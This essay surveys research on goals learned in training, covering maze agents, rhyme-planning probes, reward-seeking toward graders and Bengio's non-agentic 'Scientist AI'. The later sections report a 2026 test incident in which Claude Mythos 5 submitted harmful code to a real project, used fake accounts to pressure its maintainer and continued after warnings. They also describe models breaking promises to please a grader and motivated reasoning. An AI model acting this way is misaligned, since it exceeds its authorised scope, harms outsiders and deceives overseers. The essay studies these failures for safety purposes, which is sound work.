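Researchers have more recently tried to predict which goals training will produce. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in succession. Brown and Young then offered every agent a choice between two objects, using 276 pairs, some with colors or shapes that had not appeared in its training.

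Brown and Young gave each object a score so that the difference between two scores determined how often an agent would pick one object over the other. If a cross scores 1 more than a ring, the agent picks the cross about 73 percent of the time. If the ring scores 1 more than a diamond, the agent should pick the cross over the diamond about 88 percent of the time. When Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs. The training did not require the agents to rank objects consistently.

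Goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. If the two objects had a feature in common, the agent relied on it more and learned less about the new feature. Brown and Young could predict much of this with a model that had only a few variables and simulated the order of training. An operator might be able to use such a model to predict goals without looking inside the network.

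But predictions from one kind of maze may not carry over to another. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than color, but Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in an agent trained to find yellow lines. It chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time.

A different approach is to change what training optimizes. Suppose the coin is away from the end in 2 percent of levels. An agent that always runs to the end still gets at least 98 percent of the best possible average reward, so training for a high average may leave the habit in place. Its regret, the gap between the reward it gets and the best it could have got, is large in exactly those levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that, in its formal setting, training to minimize the largest regret across levels rules out goal misgeneralization, even when the training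 succeeds only approximately. In simple grid worlds, existing methods of this kind did better than ordinary random variation of the levels, but they did not always find the solution that the proof assumes. They also need training levels in which the intended goal and the wrong one call for different behavior.

Training can produce something like a reward that nobody specified. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied agents that were given an explicit destination but no reward for getting closer to it. The agents sought out places whose learned representations resembled that of the destination, even places far from it. This resemblance faded for places they had explored without success, so they moved on to others.

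### A rhyme prepared in advance

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found short-range planning in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, even though a language model writes only one word or part of a word at a time. The model had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before it started the second line, it already had activity representing "rabbit", and it ended the line with that word. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the line ended in "habit", and when they added activity for "green", it ended in "green", with the earlier words in the line changing to fit the new ending.

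Hanna and Ameisen argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) that only edits like these can show planning. A probe could easily predict the later outputs of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6, although counting in twos takes no plan. They count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word causes it both to write that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it.

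They tested this with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to settle on "accountant" before it can choose "an" over "a". They studied the internal activity of five sizes of the Qwen-3 model, and only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably planned ahead in this way. Turning off the features for the planned word made the models worse at choosing "an", and making those features five times as strong helped the models that had failed. Neither edit had much effect on "a", which is the more common choice.

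When writing couplets, the larger Qwen models rhymed more than half the time and often had a rhyme ready in advance, but they seldom chose the earlier words to suit it. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that editing a model's internal activity at the line break can change the rhyme in Google's Gemma 2 9B but not in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from a model's internal activity at the line break and just after it. The probes were more accurate at the line break, and the gap was wider in larger Gemma 3 models, with a difference in accuracy of 0.11 for the model with 1 billion parameters and 0.38 for the one with 27 billion. A probe's success does not show that the model uses this information to produce the rhyme.

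### A blurred map and a useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a goal that lasts through a whole task, rather than for one line as a planned rhyme does. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, a grid written in symbols and told it to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time. The instructions made the goal explicit, and the researchers wanted to know how it appeared in the model's internal activity.

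A probe that labeled each square from the model's activity was right about 70 percent of the time. It often labeled several neighboring squares as the goal, but its best guess of the goal's location was less than two squares off on average, even in 15 by 15 grids. After the model had reasoned about its move, the squares were harder to identify from its activity, but a separate decoder got the next move right 66.5 percent of the time, up from 41.5 percent before the reasoning.

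Arghal and colleagues suggest that many of the model's mistakes came from its blurred map. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one. But for every grid size, the model's moves fitted the real grid at least slightly better than they fitted the decoded map. The reverse should have been true if the decoded map fully captured what the model was acting on. The researchers attribute this to having to pick a single goal square from a blurred map, and their results improved when they allowed several.

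In one version of the task, the model had to fetch a key to open a door, and it always succeeded. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs. On average, under 3 percent of its moves were non-optimal, but 75 percent of those went towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model collected the key 67.3 percent of the time.

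Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training texts that keys mean progress in games. If so, this would be a small case of a goal nobody wrote competing with the one in the instructions. But the instructions also explained how keys work and stressed that the model must pick one up before it can open a door, so the model may have been following advice that no longer applied. Running the same grids without that passage would help separate the two explanations.

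The researchers then tried to redirect the model by copying in its activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers changed it, but only when done at the grid's symbols or just before the answer. Replacing every layer at the grid's symbols is close to giving the model a different grid to read, so it doesn't show where the goal is represented.

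*ManipScope* (2026), a set of tests for robot controllers, had a similar problem. Replacing a controller's internal representation of the future with one from a scene with a different goal changed the robot's commanded movements, but this exploratory test did not show that the replacement usefully redirected the robot towards the new goal.

### What an edit gives an operator

These studies got to different points between reading a goal and changing it:

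| Study | What researchers could read | Does the system use it? | Does editing redirect the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues; Taufeeque and colleagues | Planned moves | Yes | To another route or move |
| Simmons-Edler and colleagues | Past and future position | Not tested by editing | Not tested |
| Mini and colleagues | Position of the cheese | Yes | Partly |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Planned rhyme | Yes | Yes, within one line |
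| Hanna and Ameisen | Planned word | Yes, mainly for "an" | Often to the planned word, seldom to the right article |
| Arghal and colleagues | Blurred map with the goal | Not established | Only by copying all layers |

Operators probably benefit most from being able to predict what a network will do. They can see the Sokoban network's paths before it moves, much as they could see Shakey's plan, so they could step in before a bad push. Retargeting works less well. Shakey's operator could type in a new goal, but the edits to the maze network worked best for places near the path it already tended to take. Someone also has to find the right numbers to edit in each new network, since the same edit may work in one model and fail in another.

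Weakening a goal does not stop the system either. When Mini and colleagues weakened the mouse's pull towards cheese, it kept moving, often towards the corner. If an operator suppresses one goal in a network that has learned several, the network may switch to another that the operator might not know exists.

Edits can also have side effects. Copying the cheese channels changed some moves even when the cheese was in the same place. In the study of GPT-OSS-20B, however, copying activity between grids that called for the same move left the answer unchanged in all 144 trials. This result is reassuring, but it covers only one move in a small grid. In a model that answers questions on many subjects, such as medicine and law, the same numbers may affect many tasks, so an operator would also have to test the edited model on tasks the edit wasn't meant to change.

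Probes can also mislead, because a large one may work out the answer itself instead of finding it in the network. Bush and colleagues guarded against this by using probes with only 160 weights and comparing the results with the raw board. The probe for GPT-OSS-20B's map had millions of weights. On 11-by-11 grids, it got 75.7 percent of squares right, while a simpler probe got 39.1 percent. The network may store the map in a complicated form, or the large probe may have worked out part of the map itself. Even small probes can pick up activity that merely accompanies a plan. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change the agent's own moves, editing the channels they had identified worked 53.2 percent of the time, while edits based on an earlier probe worked 20.7 percent.

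A probe also needs labeled examples of what it is supposed to find. The researchers knew where the cheese was, so they could check which numbers changed with its position. Someone looking for a goal that nobody intended may not know what to label. A probe trained to find cheese would not reveal that the mouse was also drawn to the corner, which Mini and colleagues knew from watching where the mouse went.

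## Language-model agents: tests and incidents

Most of what we know about the goals of language-model agents comes from observing their behavior. Such an agent can work on a task for hours, using many of the programs a person would use. Its neural network was first trained to predict text, and nobody designed any part of it to hold a goal.

### From predicting text to doing a job

In pretraining, the network learns to give a high probability to the word, or part of a word, that comes next in a huge amount of existing text. The training program scores each prediction separately, so it never rewards the network for steering the text toward a particular outcome.

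Developers turn this predictor into an agent by adding a prompt and software that lets the network act repeatedly. The prompt states a task, such as finding out why a program crashes. When the network writes a command, the software runs it, adds the result to the text, and has the network continue. *ReAct* (Yao and colleagues, 2022) helped popularize this loop.

Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning. They let it attempt many tasks and make it more likely to write what it wrote in the successful attempts. The reward is for the whole attempt, so it can reinforce an early step because of what that step led to much later.

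Suppose a programmer can guess at a fix immediately, which works 30 percent of the time, or run some tests first, which raises the success rate to 80 percent. If 90 percent of the programmers in the training text guess, a model that predicts this text well will also guess at the fix 90 percent of the time. Rewarding the model for working fixes will push it towards running the tests, even though the reward is only for the fix.

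### A simulator of characters

In the influential essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer Janus argued that a pretrained model has no goals of its own, though the characters it produces may have them. For example, it can continue a text by a liar or a saint.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) illustrate this in *Role Play with Large Language Models* with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays the answerer first picks an object. If a model plays and the user asks it to reveal its object, regenerating that last reply can produce a different object each time, all of them consistent with the earlier answers. There may be no fact about which object the model had in mind. (A model can commit itself in advance, as the planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku show, so this is not true of everything it writes.)

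The view fits a freshly pretrained model best. Reinforcement learning changes the picture, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) showed how for the common case in which training also penalizes the model for departing from its pretrained behavior. The ideal result of such training is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a pretrained model cheats on a task 10 percent of the time, and only cheating earns the reward of 1. With a β of 1, the trained model cheats 23 percent of the time. With a β of 0.25, it cheats 86 percent of the time.

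While the penalty is strong, a defender of the simulator view can fairly say that training has only selected a different character. As the penalty weakens, the reward determines more of the behavior and the training text less, and eventually the model may do things that no plausible character in the text would have done.

### Ability and effort

An agent that fails at a task may be unable to do it, or able but not fully trying. Arghal and colleagues warn that consistent failure can therefore make a model look less goal-directed than it is. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate inability from lack of effort by defining goal-directedness as how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue the goal it was given.

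The researchers first tested each ability separately in simple subtasks, then used the results to estimate how well the model should do on a larger task that combined them. The larger tasks required gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out a plan. As an invented example, suppose random choices get 10 points on a building task, and a model's subtask results imply that it could get 90. If it actually gets 58, it has gained 48 of the 80 points it could have gained over random choices, a score of 0.6.

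Most of the models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were not fully goal-directed by this measure. These models are now old, and agents have since become far better at long tasks. The distinction is still useful to operators, because a model with a low score could do more than its record suggests. But the measure covers only goals that the experimenters assign, so it can't detect a goal that nobody specified.

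### Preferences on a questionnaire

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have goals that no one explicitly gave them. They repeatedly asked models to choose between two outcomes and checked whether one utility function could account for the answers. More capable models answered more consistently, and the researchers concluded that models are forming value systems of their own. Some of these values were disturbing. For example, models valued people's lives differently depending on their country.

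Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell disputed how stable such preferences are in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). They found that models' answers to questions about values shifted with small changes in format, and that results like the one about lives depended heavily on forcing the model to choose. A person forced to save one of two strangers will also pick one, but that choice doesn't show a settled opinion about the strangers' worth.

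Consistency in a model's stated preferences is weaker evidence than it seems. A model could learn a popular ranking from its training text and repeat it without contradiction, but never act on it. Control depends on whether the preferences guide what an agent does during a task, and a questionnaire can't determine that.

### Steady pursuit or a hot mess

If an agent goes wrong, it may be pursuing the wrong goal steadily or doing things that serve no goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which by running models repeatedly on the same task. Statisticians divide the average squared error into bias, which is the error that all the runs share, and variance, which is how much the runs differ:

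error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

If the right answer is 10, an agent that always answers 14 has a bias of 4, no variance and an incoherence of 0. An agent that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half is also off by 4 every time, but its answers average 10, so it has no bias and an incoherence of 1.

Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting, on every task and with every leading model they tested. The effect of model size differed between experiments. They conclude that making models larger will probably not be enough to eliminate incoherence.

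This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who fears a machine that relentlessly pursues one wrong goal. But incoherence is variance as a share of total error (squared bias plus variance), so it can rise because bias has fallen. If variance stays at 4 while bias drops from 4 to 1, incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.8 even though the agent has improved. The measure also compares separate runs. An agent that persistently pursued a different wrong goal in each run would score as highly incoherent, but could still do a lot of damage in any one of them.

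### Siding with the grader

The reward used in training need not appear anywhere in the finished system. However, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that a language model can come to represent the automated grader that scores its work, which is close to the reward.

A model that tries to please its grader looks like an honest one as long as the grader rewards honesty. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

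They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader seemed to reward finishing | Broke it if the grader seemed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Later versions also tended to side more with the grader on coding tasks, where the documents concerned style. When the documents set users against developers and left out the grader, the model's behavior changed little over the run, so the training had not just made the model more responsive to documents in general.

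This resembles the test of moving the outcome. The researchers changed only what the model believed would earn approval, and its behavior changed to match. They point out that approval could be the model's final aim or a means to something else, and their method does not distinguish the two. The experiment also provides little evidence about released models, which, unlike this one, get safety training.

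An equation from evolutionary biology, which George Price published in 1970, helps explain how such a trait can spread. It relates the change in a trait's average level to how closely the trait is associated with success. Suppose a model tries to guess what the grader wants in 20 percent of its attempts, and that these attempts succeed 80 percent of the time while the others succeed 50 percent of the time. If each round of training scales each kind of attempt in proportion to its success rate, the share of guessing attempts rises from 20 percent to 29 percent after one round, 39 percent after two, and 51 percent after three.

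*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applied the equation to a small artificial learner with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action. Traits still became more common if they tended to accompany that quality and rarer if they tended to accompany its absence, although no trait affected the reward.

Guessing what the grader wants is also useful in many kinds of task, so it gets reinforced more widely than a trick that works in only one. Højmark and colleagues therefore think further reinforcement learning will make models more likely to discover the strategy and rely on it.

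That would undermine a remedy that worked on simpler agents. Putting the coin in new places taught the CoinRun agent to go for the coin, because running to the right no longer earned reward. No such change catches a model that correctly works out what each new grader rewards, so Højmark and colleagues expect ordinary variety in training to fail.

### A real project in a simulated contest

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The test was a capture-the-flag contest, in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that internet access was deliberately on, as was standard for the institute's cyber tests at the time, and that Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off.

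Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then chose a public software project that it treated, without good evidence, as connected to the target. It submitted harmful code to the project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model continued after an outsider warned that the code was malicious, and stopped only when it reached its output limit. Nobody accepted the code, and the institute found no real harm.

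This was one of 122 runs with seven models. Ten runs included actions outside the permitted scope, and nine of those were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. In some of the contests, the organizers had mistakenly put the intended route to the data off limits. Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of its ten runs with this mistake.

Incoherence across runs is a poor guide to danger. Mythos 5's conduct varied a lot between runs, and it stayed within scope in 34 of 43, but it was very persistent within the worst run.

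### Changing what the model knew

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated "persona" in the contest. If this was a sincere mistake, better information should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this for the institute by replaying the incident with simulated tools and no internet.

Long jobs produce more text than a model can process at once, so software periodically replaces the text with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

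After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not described an attack as out of scope and harmful to a real person. But when it continued the job, it went on attacking or preparing an attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

An instruction usually changed the model's behavior, whereas evidence of harm changed only what it said. The model obeyed in 22 of 25 runs, which gives operators some reassurance, but with so few runs the true rate of disobedience could be anywhere from a few percent to 30 percent. Operators also can't forbid actions they haven't thought of.

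Five other models also often continued after saying that a real person would be harmed. The result depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between what the models said and what they did was clear in just three: Mythos 5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Mythos 5 also gave bad arguments. When it was asked whether the maintainer was real, 90 percent of its answers cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign of simulation, although many human programmers keep such files in their projects. In 12 percent, it cited dates in 2026, although the year was 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument. All 15 favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had favored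 conclusions that allow a model to finish its task. They admit that their evidence for this cause is indirect because they lacked details of the training.

### A hundred other contests

The researchers also built 100 simulated contests and ran eight models in them. The table gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not:

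| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

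Some zeros in the table are less reassuring than others. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked difficult, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might go ahead. Opus 4.8 reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs and might have gone further with a higher limit.

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to raise the possibility that their alignment was being tested, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 percent of runs. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement, while the institute says it can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognized the test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that the results it was getting were made up, so it might have behaved better or worse if it had treated them as real.

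### Goal, role or habit

Mythos 5's conduct in the worst run was goal-directed in at least one respect. It kept trying new ways to get the data it had been told to retrieve when earlier ones failed. It also set up accounts along the way, a small example of what instrumental convergence predicts. But because the prompt had supplied the goal, the incident is good evidence that a model may use unauthorized means and much weaker evidence that it may pursue a goal nobody gave it.

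Another possible explanation is that the model was playing a role. The prompt cast it as an attacker in an exercise, and in stories about such exercises, everyone the attacker meets is usually part of the game. This explanation fits what Mythos 5 wrote about personas, but it fits the replays less well, because the model changed its answers when the evidence changed but didn't change its actions. Someone defending the explanation could reply that the model plays one character when answering a question and another when partway through a task. That may be true, but it would be consistent with nearly any result, and an operator would still have to deal with whatever the model does as the second character.

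The behavior in the replays also resembles that of the rats that kept pressing a lever for pellets they no longer wanted. A fixed routine could not have handled a reviewer's objections, so any habit must have been more general, perhaps a tendency to continue a plan already under way. The replays started in the middle of an attack, and XenoSpectrum reports that models almost never stopped an attack they had begun, although recognizing harm early made attacks less likely.

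A devaluation test would help separate these explanations. Experimenters could tell the model during an attack that the organizers already have the data and no longer need the model to retrieve it. An agent that wanted only to deliver the data should stop, while one acting out of habit might continue. An agent seeking a grader's approval might also continue if it expected the grader to count retrievals, so the experimenters would have to vary that expectation too, as Højmark and colleagues did.

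Even a full set of such tests would show only what the behavior depends on. They would not show whether one internal state represents the outcome and guides every step, or whether many separate tendencies together produce the same behavior. To tell which, researchers would have to find the state and edit it, as they did in the cheese experiment. The model's written reasoning cannot replace that experiment, since Mythos 5 gave reasons that did not explain its actions.

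### Keeping AI a predictor

If the trouble begins when a predictor becomes an agent, developers could stop before that stage. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and colleagues proposed this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals. One part would produce theories to explain the data, and another would use them to calculate the probability of an answer. The system would treat a sentence in its training text as evidence that somebody wrote it, not as a fact or something to imitate.

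It would also average the predictions of several theories, weighted by each theory's probability. Suppose an action has a 1 percent risk of causing harm under a theory with a probability of 0.9, and a 60 percent risk under a rival theory with a probability of 0.1. The weighted average is 6.9 percent, while an overconfident system that used only the most probable theory would report 1 percent. Bengio and colleagues suggest using such estimates as a guardrail that blocks an agent's action when the risk is above a set limit. In June 2025, Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

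The replays of the July incident offer some indirect support for using a separate guardrail. With enough evidence in the summary, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that an attack would do harm, even though it attacked when left to continue. A guardrail that only had to answer the question might have blocked the attack. But with little or no added evidence, Mythos 5 often also answered wrongly, so the guardrail would have to judge harm more accurately than the agent.

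A guardrail would also have to be right very often. If it misses 1 in 100 harmful plans, and an agent comes up with 100 different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 63 percent, assuming the misses are independent.

### Forecasts that come true

One objection is that predictions affect the world. Suppose a bank's customers read a forecast of its collapse, and the real chance of collapse is 0.1 + 0.8*p* when the published forecast is *p*. A forecast of 0.5 is the only accurate one, because it produces a chance of exactly 0.5. But if the forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and what happens (1 for a collapse, 0 for none), the average penalties are:

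| Published forecast | Real chance of collapse | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

The accurate forecast gets the worst result. Training on this penalty would favor a forecaster that declared collapse certain and, by doing so, made it nearly certain. *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proved that the usual ways of scoring forecasts have this problem in general.

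The problem goes away if training uses only events that the forecasts could not have influenced, such as those in existing text. Bengio and colleagues rely on a safeguard of this sort. The drawback is that a forecast made as if nobody would read it may be wrong once people do. The bank's customers, for example, would be given a forecast of 0.1, and the real chance would then be 0.18.

The other objection is that users will add the goals back. Anyone can ask a good predictor which action is most likely to achieve something, carry it out, report the result and ask again. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people will do this because agents are more useful and earn more money. So far, people have done this with language models. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 as a model that answered messages, and later that month a programmer published Auto-GPT,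 which ran GPT-4 in a loop to pursue whatever goal the user typed.

Bengio and colleagues intend the guardrail partly as protection against agents that other people build. It can protect only against agents whose operators install it, so the proposal also needs rules about who may run a powerful predictor and what they may connect it to. Those rules would have to restrain people who have a strong commercial reason to write the short program that turns a predictor into an agent.
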